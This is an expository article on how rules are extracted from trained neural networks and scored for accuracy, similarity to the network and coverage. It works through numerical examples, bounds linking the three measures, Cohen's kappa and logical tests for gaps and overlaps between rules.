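# Accuracy, similarity and coverage of rules extracted from neural networks

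## How rules are extracted from a network and applied to an input

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into IF–THEN rules that people can read. A hospital may have a network that reliably sorts patients into "at risk" and "not at risk" from thirty measurements, even though nobody on the staff can explain why it put a particular patient in one group. A doctor can check and dispute a rule such as "IF age is above 60 AND systolic blood pressure is above 150, THEN at risk". Extracted rules are evaluated on accuracy, similarity and coverage. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the rules give the true label. Similarity, which most papers call fidelity, is the share for which they give the same output as the network. Coverage is the share to which at least one rule applies, not counting any catch-all rule. All three depend on how the rules are extracted and applied.

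Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the idea of extracting rules from neural networks to expert systems that Gallant built around such networks at the end of the 1980s. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, collected 89 papers on these methods. The earliest dates from 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s. After a lull, the topic revived as researchers returned to interpreting networks.

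### Networks and rules

A classifying network is a function that takes a list of numbers describing one case (the input) and returns one label from a fixed set. The numbers pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. Usually the last layer has one unit per label, and the network outputs the label whose unit has the largest value. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains that people cannot understand such a function just by reading its weights because there are hundreds or thousands of them, the effect of one feature depends on the values of others, and the units in the middle layers often match no concept that anyone in the field would recognise.

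A rule has conditions, which are tests on the input, and a conclusion, which is a label. It fires on an input that meets all its conditions. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) treats a rule as a claim that the network's output satisfies the conclusion for every possible input that meets the conditions, so one counterexample refutes the rule.

Craven has an example small enough to check by hand. A network with a single unit takes five yes/no features, coded as 1 and 0, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. It outputs 1 when the weighted sum exceeds 9, and 0 otherwise. Three rules describe it:

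- IF x1 AND x2 AND x3, THEN 1
- IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5, THEN 1
- IF x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5, THEN 1

In the rule with x1, x2 and NOT x5, the two features that are present contribute 6 + 4 = 10, which is already over 9. The rule leaves x3 and x4 open, but x3 can only add 4 and x4 adds nothing, so the output is 1 whatever their values. Without the condition NOT x5, x5 could lower the sum to 6, so the shorter rule is false. The network outputs 1 on eight of the 32 possible inputs. At least one of the three rules fires on each of those eight, and none fires on any other input. The rules therefore reproduce the network perfectly, provided that an input on which no rule fires counts as a 0.

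Larger networks rarely allow this. Wurm describes the ideal as a small set of rules that takes little computation to obtain, always matches the network, and determines the output for every input. But Wurm proves that checking whether given rules hold for a network is co-NP-complete, even with one of the simplest activation functions. No known algorithm for such problems stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows. In practice, one can instead run the rules on a sample of inputs and count how often they match the network.

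### Two routes from a network to rules

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record its outputs, and look for rules that give the same outputs for the same inputs. Craven's algorithm, TREPAN, queries the network and uses the outputs to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests. Each path from the top of the tree to one of its ends is a rule. Every input follows exactly one path, so exactly one rule applies to it.

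*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) takes the same approach with a different search method. Its program keeps a population of 100 candidate rule sets, scores each by how often its output matches the network's, and recombines and mutates them over 200 generations. When the original training data are unavailable, it draws random points within each feature's range and has the network label them. The method needs no access to the weights, so it works on any network that one can run. Its weakness is that it has evidence only about the points it queried.

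Earlier researchers tried to search the space of possible rules directly. With n yes/no features there are 3ⁿ possible rules for a label, because each feature can appear, appear negated or be absent. For thirty features that is about 200 trillion rules. Saito and Nakano, whose 1988 method Craven reviews, limited the number of conditions in a rule and considered only combinations that occurred in the training data. They also tested each candidate rule with just two queries to the network. The first turned on the features the rule required and turned everything else off. The second also turned on the features the rule forbade. A rule passed if the label appeared in the first query and disappeared in the second, but a rule could pass and still be wrong about the network.

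Gallant's stricter test varies every feature that the rule leaves open over its whole range, computes the range of values that can result in each later layer, and accepts the rule only if the label holds throughout. It never accepts a false rule, but it rejects some true ones because the calculation treats the units in the middle layers as independent of one another. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, refined this into validity interval analysis, which also works backwards from the outputs. Zhou counts that method as pedagogical because its rules run straight from inputs to outputs, but it needs the network's weights, so the two routes are less distinct than their names suggest.

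Decompositional methods examine the network's units and weights, find rules for each unit separately, and then chain the rules together. In another of Craven's examples, a network has three middle units: h1 is on when x1 and x2 are, h2 is on when x2, x3 and x4 are, and h3 is on when x5 is. The output is 1 when any of the three is on. Replacing each unit's name with its condition gives three rules that refer only to the inputs.

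In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) explain how to find the rules for one unit. They assume that every unit is either fully on or fully off, and look for sets of incoming links whose combined weights push the unit past its threshold whatever the other links carry. The sign of a weight determines whether a feature can appear in a rule plain or negated, so the number of possible rules for n incoming links falls from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ, which is still about a billion for thirty links. Even with a limit on the search, their version of this procedure produced about 300 rules on each of two molecular biology problems.

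Their alternative, called MofN, groups links with similar weights, gives every link in a group the group's average weight, deletes groups that make no difference and retrains the biases. It writes rules of the form "IF at least 3 of these 4 conditions hold", each of which can replace four ordinary rules. The rules describe this edited network, so the editing can make them disagree with the original. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that unless extracted rules copy every unit and link, they may miss inputs to which the network gives the label and match inputs to which it does not, generally because the rules leave out many small weights whose combined effect can change the output.

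Craven finds that decompositional methods usually need less computation but are less widely applicable, since they depend on assumptions about the units. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches by examining the units but writing rules directly from inputs to outputs.

### From rules to an answer

A collection of rules does not yet determine an output for every input. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, illustrate the difficulty with three rules about flights, each giving a probability of delay:

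- Snow rule: IF the season is winter AND it is snowing, THEN 0.72
- Evening rule: IF departure is between 17:00 and 21:00 AND the airport is a large hub, THEN 0.35
- Turnaround rule: IF the aircraft's previous flight was late AND the turnaround is under 40 minutes, THEN 0.68

A final ELSE gives 0.15. Let any probability above one half mean "delayed".

Suppose a flight is scheduled to leave a small airport at noon in July, on an aircraft that arrived late and has half an hour on the ground. Only the turnaround rule fires, so the output is "delayed".

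In Yang and van Leeuwen's example, a flight leaves a large hub at 18:30 on December 20th, in snowfall. The snow rule and the evening rule both fire, but they conflict: the first predicts "delayed" and the second "on time". (Rules that fire together and agree, as often happens in Craven's five-feature network, cause no problem.) An ordered rule list (IF, ELSE IF, ELSE IF) resolves the conflict by using the highest rule that fires, so the flight is "delayed" if the snow rule is on top and "on time" if the evening rule is. An unordered rule set needs some other procedure. Many methods rank the rules by quality and use the best one that fires. They may measure quality by the rule's accuracy on past data or by its F1 score, which balances how often the rule is right against how many cases of its class it catches.

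Other methods combine the rules. The unordered version of CN2, an older algorithm, takes an average weighted by the number of past cases behind each rule. If 100 past flights met the conditions of the snow rule and 300 met those of the evening rule, the average is (72 + 105)/400, or 0.44, and the flight is labelled "on time". If 100 flights had met the conditions of each rule, the average would be 0.535 and the same flight would be labelled "delayed". Kodavanti and colleagues attach a coefficient to each rule's conclusion and output the label with the largest total. A method can also avoid conflict by using rules for only one label and giving the other label to any input that no rule covers.

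Each of these choices affects how a reader should interpret the rules. In a list with the snow rule on top, the evening rule means "IF it is not a snowy winter day AND departure is between 17:00 and 21:00 AND the airport is a large hub". Yang and van Leeuwen argue that ranking by quality has the same effect but makes it harder to see, because the printed rules do not show which one takes precedence. They propose using the probability of delay among all flights that meet either rule's conditions, so that both rules keep their printed meaning. Identical rules can give different outputs under different procedures, so for measurement the procedure is part of the rule set.

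No rule matches a flight from a small airport on a July morning with a punctual aircraft. The usual remedy is a default rule, which has no conditions and supplies the output when no other rule applies. The ELSE above is a default rule, and it labels this flight "on time". Kodavanti and colleagues assign the most common label to the default rule so that the other rules can specialise in exceptions, such as the markers of a disease. A default rule guarantees an output, but that output reflects only that no other rule matched the flight. Alternatives are to withhold an answer, pass the input to a second model (a fallback model), or use the conclusion of the rule whose conditions the input comes closest to meeting.

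### What the rules are scored on, and against what

Seen data are the inputs from which a method extracted the rules. Unseen data are inputs that were not used to extract the rules, prune them or choose between candidate sets. The distinction matters because a set with one narrow rule for each seen input could reproduce every output for those inputs and fire on almost no others. Seen data need not be the data on which the network was trained. When Kodavanti and colleagues extracted rules from random points, the patient records used to train the network were unseen data for the rules.

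Each input has two labels against which one can score the rules, the true label and the network's. In Craven's example with five features, the network and the rules both output 1 for an input with x1 and x2 on and the rest off. If the true label is 0, the rules match the network but misclassify the input. Getting the network's label for another input takes only a moment, while finding the true label may require a biopsy.

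Papers do not always distinguish agreement with the network from agreement with the true labels. Kodavanti and colleagues define an "accuracy" objective that counts agreement with the network, but their tables of "accuracy" give the network itself a score of 0.749 on one set of diabetes data. The network would agree with itself perfectly, so the tables must measure agreement with the true labels. Wurm avoids the word "fidelity" because other authors often use it for agreement with the training data.

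The standard vocabulary comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. They classify extraction methods by, among other things, how much of the network's internal structure the methods examine, and they judge the quality of the rules by four criteria. Zhou (2004), who still called this the prevailing framework, gives the usual definitions. Fidelity is agreement with the network on test examples, and accuracy is agreement with the correct labels. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training sessions classify test examples in the same way. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule.

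Coverage is not one of the four original criteria, so a report that follows them exactly can leave out how often only a default rule applied. Later authors have added coverage in various forms. El Mekkaoui and colleagues add "completeness", the proportion of input examples that the rules cover, to the original criteria. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, reports the fraction of test nodes on which each rule fires.

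## Accuracy and similarity: matching the truth and matching the network

Zhou writes similarity and accuracy as formulas over a set X of test inputs. If h(x) is the true label of an input x, N(x) the network's output and R(x) the rules' output, then, in slightly simplified notation:

- similarity = 1 − Prob{R(x) ≠ N(x)}
- accuracy = 1 − Prob{R(x) ≠ h(x)}

Prob is the share of inputs in X on which the two labels differ. If the rules and the network differ on 80 of 1,000 inputs, similarity is 1 − 0.08, or 92%. Replacing R(x) with N(x) in the second formula gives the network's accuracy. The formulas need an R(x) for every x, which a default rule guarantees. Without a default rule, the evaluator has to decide how to score inputs on which no rule fires.

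The true label can be a preference. Qiu, Najm and colleagues (2022) present *PBRE*, a method for extracting rules from networks that run smart homes. They measure accuracy against the resident's habits, such as the light level the resident would have chosen.

Some papers use "fidelity" to mean something other than similarity. In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) define it as the rules' accuracy as a percentage of the network's accuracy, which doesn't compare individual outputs. Wurm notes that "fidelity" and "completeness" can also refer to whether the rules leave only one possible output for each input. Readers can be sure what a fidelity score measures only by checking which two lists of labels the paper compared.

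### How the figures limit one another

Suppose a network sorts 1,000 patients into "at risk" and "not at risk", and the rules extracted from it do the same. Comparing both with the true labels gives four groups:

| | Rules right | Rules wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 850 | 50 |
| Network wrong | 30 | 70 |

The network is right on 850 + 50 = 900 patients, so its accuracy is 90%. The rules are right on 850 + 30 = 880, so their accuracy is 88%. The network and the rules agree on the 850 patients they both get right. They also agree on the 70 they both get wrong, because with two classes there is only one wrong label for each patient. Similarity is therefore 920 out of 1,000, or 92%.

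The network's accuracy and the similarity together narrow the rules' accuracy to a range, but don't determine it exactly. The rules and the network disagree on 80 patients, and on each of them exactly one of the two is right. The network is right on 900 patients overall. If it were right on all 80 disagreements, the rules would be right on 820 patients. If the rules were right on all 80, they would be right on 980. The rules' accuracy must therefore lie between 82% and 98%. It is 88% because the network is right on 50 of the disagreements and the rules are right on 30.

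Now write a for the network's accuracy, f for similarity and r for rule accuracy. The share of disagreements is 1 − f, so the same reasoning gives a lowest value of a − (1 − f) and a highest value of a + (1 − f). Both need a correction when disagreements are very common. The rules can gain only on the network's mistakes, which make up a share 1 − a. If there are more disagreements than mistakes, the surplus, a − f, must be losses, and the best possible accuracy is 1 − (a − f). In the same way, the rules cannot lose more than the share a that the network had right. Any disagreements beyond that must be gains, so accuracy cannot fall below 1 − a − f. Absolute values cover all the cases at once:

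|a + f − 1| ≤ r ≤ 1 − |a − f|

The lower limit applies even when the rules match the network poorly. If a network is 60% accurate and the rules contradict it on 80% of inputs, the rules must still be right on at least 20% of all inputs.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, reached the same pair of expressions by comparing people and image-classifying networks on the same pictures. They asked how often two observers with given accuracies can both be right or both be wrong, which with two classes means giving the same label. So any two of the three figures (network accuracy, rule accuracy and similarity) limit the third by the same formula. All three determine the whole table, since the share of cases on which both are right equals (a + r + f − 1)/2. For the patients this is (0.90 + 0.88 + 0.92 − 1)/2 = 0.85.

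With three or more classes, the network and the rules can both be wrong and still disagree. For example, given a handwritten 4, one may output 9 and the other 7. The upper limit on the rules' accuracy is unchanged, and the lower limit becomes a + f − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. For a network with 90% accuracy and rules with 92% similarity, the range is still 82% to 98%. But the three figures no longer determine the groups, because they do not include the number of inputs that received two different wrong labels.

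### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou had a practical reason to worry about the two measures. An algorithm that he and two colleagues published in 2003 produced rules with high similarity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and the reverse in another. Which configuration should a user prefer? The standard criteria ask for both qualities and give no way to choose. His argument that the two can conflict runs as follows:

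1. A good rule set should have high similarity and high accuracy.
2. Networks make mistakes, so a new test input t may turn up for which N(t) differs from h(t).
3. One can modify the rules so that they output either label for t.
4. If the rules output N(t), their accuracy falls. If they output h(t), their similarity falls.

Improving similarity does not necessarily improve accuracy, or vice versa. At 100% similarity, the rules repeat all of the network's mistakes, so their accuracy equals the network's. Zhou cites half a dozen papers in which the rules were more accurate than the network they were extracted from. This can also happen when the inputs come from a different population. Making such rules match the network perfectly would remove their advantage in accuracy.

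Zhou traces the dilemma to a confusion between two goals. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the aim is to use the network to get an accurate classifier that people can understand. Similarity has no bearing on that aim, so Zhou drops it and keeps accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the aim is to understand a particular network. For this aim he drops accuracy, and he regards rules that are more accurate than the network as undesirable, since they cannot be used to understand how it works. Of his own two configurations, the accurate one suits the first aim and the faithful one suits the second.

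The fourth step holds only for inputs that the network gets wrong. On all others, N(t) and h(t) are the same label, so rules that match one match both. An input that the network gets wrong can add to similarity or to rule accuracy but not both, so the two scores can sum to at most 1 + a. For a network with 90% accuracy, the maximum is 190%. Rules could reach it with 100% similarity and 90% accuracy, with 90% similarity and 100% accuracy, or with any combination in between.

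The rules for the 1,000 patients have 92% similarity and 88% accuracy, which add up to 180%, ten points below the maximum of 190%. The gap comes from the 50 patients on whom only the network is right, because each of them lowers both scores. Rules that corrected those 50 answers and changed no others would have 97% similarity and 93% accuracy. Until the rules reach that maximum, it is possible to improve one score without lowering the other.

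The third step is also somewhat idealised. A rule applies to a whole region of inputs, so changing its output for t usually changes it for t's neighbours as well. Rules altered to copy a mistake at t may then differ from the network at nearby points where the network is right, and so score lower on both accuracy and similarity. The choice also does not always arise, because when a method draws random points and has the network label them, there are no true labels to show which outputs are mistakes. Zhou suspected that the dilemma depends on the amount of training data and on the complexity of the task and the network, and left that question for later work.

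### How often the conflict arises

*Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that allow a check. Its method builds a rule for each training input by adding one threshold condition at a time, always the one that most improves agreement with the model. It then selects rules, starting with those that cover the most training inputs, until every training input has at least one. Besides the usual scores, the paper reports the rules' accuracy on the test inputs where rules and model agree. Multiplying this accuracy by similarity gives the share of test inputs on which both are right, and subtraction gives the shares in the other groups.

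The table below does this for two of their two-class problems. In one, an image network separates happy faces from all others in 7,178 test pictures. In the other, an ensemble of 25 small networks classifies 351 radar measurements of the ionosphere.

| | Faces | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| Similarity | 93.1% | 97.8% |
| Rule accuracy | 86.2% | 93.8% |
| Rule accuracy where rules and network agree | 91.4% | 94.3% |
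| Both right | 85.0% | 92.2% |
| Both wrong | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Only network right | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Only rules right | 1.2% | 1.6% |

For the faces, the rules disagree with the network on about 7% of pictures, and the network is right on five out of six of those. Most of the disagreements therefore lower both similarity and accuracy, and better rules could improve both. Zhou's conflict between the two measures arises only on the 1.2% of pictures where the rules correct the network. The network misclassifies 9.2% of pictures, and the rules repeat most of these mistakes, on 8.0% of all pictures.

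On the ionosphere data, by contrast, the rules are more accurate than the ensemble, and perfect similarity would lower their accuracy from 93.8% to 92.8%. This is the situation Zhou described, but the evidence for it is slight. One percentage point is only three or four of the 351 measurements, and the scores varied by about half a point between repetitions of the experiment.

Accuracy and similarity have the least room to conflict when the network is very accurate. Bologna and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy, then extracted rules with 96.4% similarity and 96.1% accuracy. The network misclassifies fewer than six images in a thousand, so copying all its mistakes could lower the rules' accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. The rules disagree with the network on 3.6% of images, and in nearly all of these cases the network is right and the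 rules are wrong.

When rules for different classes fire on the same input, the method keeps only those that agree with the network. This raises similarity, but the rules could not settle these conflicts on their own. Such conflicts may well be common for the faces, which have nearly 6,800 rules. The paper also doesn't say how it scores test inputs on which no rule fires, so some of the disagreements may be cases where the rules gave no answer.

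When the rules and the network give a face the same label, that label is right 91.4% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the network on all faces. The gain is small because the two rarely disagree, and the network is usually right when they do. Disagreement is more informative, since the network's accuracy then falls to about 83% and the rules' accuracy to about 17%.

### Whether to drop a measure

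Zhou's distinction is a good guide to choosing a configuration, but it is less convincing as advice about what to report, because many users care about both accuracy and similarity. For example, a hospital might keep its network in service and use the rules to explain it. Similarity measures how well the rules describe the network. But the staff may want that description to find the network's mistakes, and they can't distinguish a rule that copies a mistake from any other rule without comparing it with the true diagnoses.

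A hospital that replaces the network with the rules will care most about accuracy. But if the network has been through a year of trials, the hospital can use similarity to judge how far the trial results apply to the rules. If the rules agree with the network on 99% of the trial inputs, their accuracy on those inputs is within one percentage point of the network's.

Zhou is right that a more accurate rule set may describe the network less well. But each time the rules correct one of the network's errors, they disagree with the network, which already lowers similarity. Reporting accuracy alongside similarity is therefore harmless as long as nobody selects the rules for accuracy. Combining the measures does more harm. Qiu and colleagues average accuracy, similarity and coverage into a single score of "general performance", on which Zhou's two configurations could score the same even though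 they suit opposite purposes.

Similarity is also of limited use for Zhou's second aim, understanding how the network works. Geirhos and colleagues point out that Quicksort and Mergesort, two standard procedures for sorting a list, always return the same result but use different steps. Likewise, rules with 100% similarity would reproduce the network's outputs but could reach them by different steps.

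### Why close accuracies do not prove high similarity

If the rules have high similarity to the network, their accuracies must be close, but close accuracies don't guarantee high similarity. Trieu and Son nevertheless infer high similarity from close accuracies. Their system works backwards through a network's layers, uses a decision-tree learner to find rules for each layer from the values of its units, and writes the result as a logic program. They tested it on 1,000 artificial inputs, each made up of ten random numbers between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1, and the other eight numbers don't affect it.

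In Trieu and Son's best configuration, the network had an accuracy of 96.3% and the rules 94%. They argue, correctly, that rules that closely mirror a network should have an accuracy close to the network's. They then take the close accuracies as a demonstration of high fidelity. By their definition, fidelity would be 94/96.3, or about 97.6%.

The network is wrong on 37 inputs and the rules on 60. If the network's 37 mistakes are all among the rules' 60, the two disagree on only 23 inputs, and similarity is 97.7%. If they never make a mistake on the same input, they disagree on 97, and similarity is 90.3%. Every value in between fits the published accuracies equally well. Because the rules come from the network's own internal values, they probably share many of its mistakes, so the true similarity may well be near the top of this range. Comparing the outputs input by input would give the exact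 figure, using only the data already needed to calculate the two accuracies.

The range of possible similarity is wider for a harder version of the task, in which the label depends on three of the numbers. The network's accuracy there was 91.9% and the rules' was 83.4%, so similarity could be anywhere from 75.3% to 91.5%.

*Bern2Edge* (2026), on a method for running networks on small devices, compares its rules with those of an earlier method, ECLAIRE, on a standard set of census records. The two sets of rules were almost equally accurate, at 84.4% for the new method and 84.6% for ECLAIRE. But the new rules matched their network on 91.8% of inputs and ECLAIRE's matched on fewer, even though ECLAIRE needed about 396 rules and the new method about 44.

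The same problem arises when engineers compress a language model by storing its weights less precisely. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) shows that the compressed copy can keep the original's accuracy while changing which questions it gets right. It also proves that, for any number of classes, the share of questions both models get right is at least the sum of their accuracies minus 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of the two accuracies. For Trieu and Son's first task, these bounds mean the network and the rules are both right on between 90.3% and 94% of inputs.

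### Rare classes and agreement by chance

Even a directly measured similarity can mislead if one class is rare. Suppose a network labels 100 of 1,000 patients "at risk", the rules label 60 "at risk", and the two agree on 920. Let k be the number whom both label "at risk". The disagreements are then the network's other 100 − k and the rules' other 60 − k. They must add up to 80, so k is 40:

| | Rules: at risk | Rules: not at risk |
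|---|---|---|
| Network: at risk | 40 | 60 |
| Network: not at risk | 20 | 880 |

Similarity is 92%, but the rules reproduce only 40% of the network's "at risk" decisions, which are presumably the ones the doctors want explained. A third of the patients the rules label "at risk" are "not at risk" according to the network. A single default rule that labelled everyone "not at risk" would have a similarity of 90%.

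Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists and doctors use to compare two people's judgements, corrects for this. It asks how far the observed agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the rules assigned the same number of each label at random. The network and the rules would then both label 0.10 × 0.06 of the patients "at risk" and 0.90 × 0.94 "not at risk", for a total agreement of 0.852. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.852)/(1 − 0.852), or about 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The rule set that labels everyone "not at risk" has a kappa of exactly 0. If the network and the rules had each split the patients evenly between the classes, the same 92% similarity would have given a kappa of 0.84.

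The maximum possible kappa is sometimes below 1. Here the network labels 100 patients "at risk" and the rules label only 60, so they must disagree on at least 40 patients. That limits kappa to about 0.73, which makes 0.46 look a little less poor.

Geirhos and colleagues apply kappa to right and wrong answers instead of labels, to test whether two observers make mistakes on the same pictures more often than expected from their accuracies alone. Two observers with 90% accuracy whose mistakes are unrelated are both right on 81% of pictures and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. In the experiments, sixteen standard image networks made very similar mistakes to one another. Kappa between the networks and people was close to zero on two of the three sets of altered pictures.

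For the first 1,000 patients, with accuracies of 90% and 88%, chance agreement in this sense is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.804, and kappa is about 0.59. The rules share more of the network's mistakes than an unrelated classifier with the same accuracy would. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that this version of kappa cannot be high if the two accuracies are far apart, and that it is undefined if both are perfect. On Trieu and Son's harder task, the gap between 91.9% and 83.4% limits kappa to about 0.61, even if the rules repeat all of the network's mistakes. This version also requires true labels, whereas the version for predicted labels needs only the outputs of the network and the rules.

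Both versions become unstable when chance agreement is close to 1, because the denominator is then tiny. Suppose the network and the rules each label ten of 1,000 patients "at risk". If five patients are in both groups, kappa is 0.49 and similarity is 99.0%. If six are, kappa rises to 0.60 but similarity only to 99.2%. For a class this small, the count of shared "at risk" labels, such as five out of ten, is easier to interpret than similarity or kappa.

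## Coverage: how many inputs the rules can answer

When no rule applies to a patient, a default rule can still supply a label, and accuracy and similarity count that label like any other. Coverage shows how often this happens. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, define it in two steps. The cover of a rule is the set of inputs that meet its conditions. The coverage of a rule set is the size of the union of its rules' covers, divided by the number of inputs N:

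coverage = |cover(r₁) ∪ cover(r₂) ∪ … ∪ cover(rₖ)| / N

An input counts once toward coverage if at least one rule fires on it, regardless of how many rules fire or what they conclude. Coverage excludes the default rule, which would cover every input.

### Why the rules' shares do not add up

Suppose the snow, evening and turnaround rules from the flight example fire on 100, 300 and 200 of 1,000 seen flights. These three numbers are the rules' supports. They add up to 600, but some flights meet the conditions of more than one rule:

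| Rules that fire | Flights |
|---|---|
| Snow only | 40 |
| Evening only | 190 |
| Turnaround only | 100 |
| Snow and evening | 30 |
| Snow and turnaround | 20 |
| Evening and turnaround | 70 |
| All three | 10 |
| None | 540 |

At least one rule fires on 460 flights, so coverage is 46%. Adding up the rules' supports gives 60% because the sum counts 120 flights twice and ten flights three times. If a paper gives only each rule's support, coverage could be anywhere from 30% (the largest rule's support) to 60% (the sum).

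For the same reason, how much coverage a rule adds depends on the rules already in the set. The turnaround rule covers 200 flights by itself. It adds 120 flights to those covered by the evening rule, and only 100 if the set also contains the snow rule. A rule's contribution can shrink as the set grows but never increase, a property that mathematicians call submodularity.

Coverage also counts inputs on which the rules conflict. The evening rule predicts "on time" and the other two predict "delayed", so the rules conflict on 30 + 70 + 10 = 110 of the 460 covered flights. The output for those flights depends on the procedure for resolving conflicts. Only 350 flights, or 35% of all flights, get the same prediction from every rule that fires.

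### Other quantities that go by the same name

Some papers use "coverage" to describe a single rule. In *RLIE* (2025), a language model writes rules in ordinary English and then judges whether each one applies to each training example. The method defines a rule's coverage as the share of examples to which it applies, and discards rules below a threshold. This filter can lower the coverage of the whole set. A threshold of 15% would discard the snow rule, leaving the 40 flights that only this rule covers without a rule.

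The share of classes that have a rule is different from the share of inputs the rules cover. In tests by Qiu and colleagues on six standard data sets, the number of extracted rules always equalled the number of classes. That keeps the rule set short, but it doesn't determine how many inputs the rules cover. The flight rules include at least one for each label and still miss more than half the flights.

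Coverage of the data can also differ from coverage of the input space, meaning all the inputs that could occur. The conditions in Qiu and colleagues' rules are ranges from the smallest to the largest value among the seen inputs merged into a rule, so the rules cover every seen input. The ranges can still leave gaps. For a resident who is working, one rule applies when the outdoor light is between 0.35 and 243.28 lux and another when it is between 246 and 357 lux, so neither applies at 245 lux.

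The share of the input space that a rule covers can differ widely from the share of the data it covers. With yes/no features, a rule with k conditions always covers 1/2ᵏ of the input space, so a rule with five conditions covers about 3%. Among real patients, the same five conditions might hold for nearly everyone or for nobody. Coverage of the data is usually more useful because it weights inputs by how often they occur, but it applies only to the population the data came from.

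### What a default rule hides

Coverage should be reported without the default rule for two reasons. Counting it would give 100% coverage to every rule set that has one, even a set with no other rules. Antony and colleagues also object that people who receive a decision from a default rule cannot learn why, and that no expert has checked the logic behind it.

A reader can sometimes reconstruct a reason from the rules that did not fire. The punctual aircraft leaving a small airport on a July morning was labelled "on time" by default. It was not winter, which rules out the snow rule, and the previous flight was punctual, which rules out the turnaround rule. These two facts guarantee the label, because the evening rule would also have given "on time". Such an explanation needs a failed condition from every rule that could have changed the answer. This is easy with two rules, but with forty the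 explanation would be too long for most people to follow.

Low coverage is therefore not always a defect. Craven's three rules for the network with five yes/no features cover only 25% of the input space, but with a default of 0 they match the network on every input, because they cover 100% of the inputs it labels 1 and 0% of those it labels 0. For a rule set that describes only one class, coverage split by the network's label is more informative than the overall figure.

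### Testing for gaps and overlaps

Counting uncovered inputs in a sample cannot show that none exist elsewhere. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, give a logical test for whether an input can ever reach the default rule. Let L₁ to Lᵣ be the conditions of the r ordinary rules, and let B be the background knowledge, meaning the constraints that every possible input satisfies. Some input reaches the default if and only if this formula can be true:

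B ∧ ¬L₁ ∧ ¬L₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Lᵣ

In words, the test is whether some possible input satisfies no rule's full set of conditions. Similarly, two rules i and j overlap if and only if B ∧ Lᵢ ∧ Lⱼ can be true, meaning that some possible input meets both sets of conditions.

Siala and colleagues illustrate their tests with four rules:

- Rule 1: IF salary > 0 AND size ≠ 140 AND age > 10 AND colour is blue AND weight > 80, THEN 1
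- Rule 2: IF salary > 0 AND size = 140, THEN 1
- Rule 3: IF salary > 0 AND weight > 90, THEN 1
- Rule 4: IF size > 120 AND weight < 85, THEN 0

The background knowledge includes the constraint that people have a salary if and only if they are at least 18. Rules 3 and 4 cannot overlap, because no weight is both above 90 and below 85. Rules 1 and 4 can overlap, since both fire on a salaried 30-year-old with size 130, weight 82 and the colour blue, and they give different labels. The default can also apply, for example to a 16-year-old with no salary and size 110, who fails the first three rules on age and salary and the fourth on size.

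Background knowledge can change the result. Suppose a lender has two rules, "IF employed, THEN approve" and "IF salary is at most 50,000, THEN refuse". Only an unemployed applicant with a salary above 50,000 could reach the default. If B excludes such applicants, the default is unreachable and the rules cover everyone. If the user leaves that constraint out of B, the test finds a gap that no real applicant falls into. Leaving out a constraint never hides a real gap, but a false constraint in B can hide one by excluding applicants who do exist.

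An unreachable default guarantees 100% coverage on any data that satisfy B. A reachable default may apply to one input in a million or to half of them, and the only way to find out is to count on data. Testing whether the default is reachable also takes more work than comparing two rules, which often only requires intersecting their ranges feature by feature. An input reaches the default only if it fails at least one condition in every rule, and the number of possible combinations of failed conditions multiplies with each rule. Siala and colleagues use a SAT solver for this test, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true.

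They ran the overlap test on rule sets from Orange and Boomer, two widely used tools that learn rules from data rather than from networks. In the Orange rule sets, which averaged 175 rules, about 50% of the pairs of rules with different conclusions could fire on the same input. In the Boomer rule sets, 99% could. Boomer adds up the votes of many rules, so overlap is part of its design. The test counts overlaps on any possible input, so some of them may involve inputs that never occur in practice.

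Coverage is less informative when rules with different conclusions can fire on the same input. Such an input still counts as covered, but a rule that fires may not explain the output. If no such conflict is possible, the conditions of a rule that fires are enough to guarantee the output.

### High accuracy with low coverage

Antony and colleagues measured how much of the test data existing methods cover. They used twelve data sets: ten standard ones, and two on diagnosing cognitive impairment from the results of neuropsychological tests. Their comparison included three earlier methods. IDS selects rules from a large pool by weighing accuracy against several measures of readability. RIPPER adds rules one at a time, each aimed at inputs that the earlier rules missed. DefragTrees merges neighbouring regions of a tree ensemble, a model that combines many decision trees. The authors' own two methods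 are GRA and GDY. Averaged over the twelve data sets, the results were:

| | IDS | RIPPER | DefragTrees | GRA | GDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 35% | 31% | 90% | 97% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 80% | 76% | 85% | 84% |
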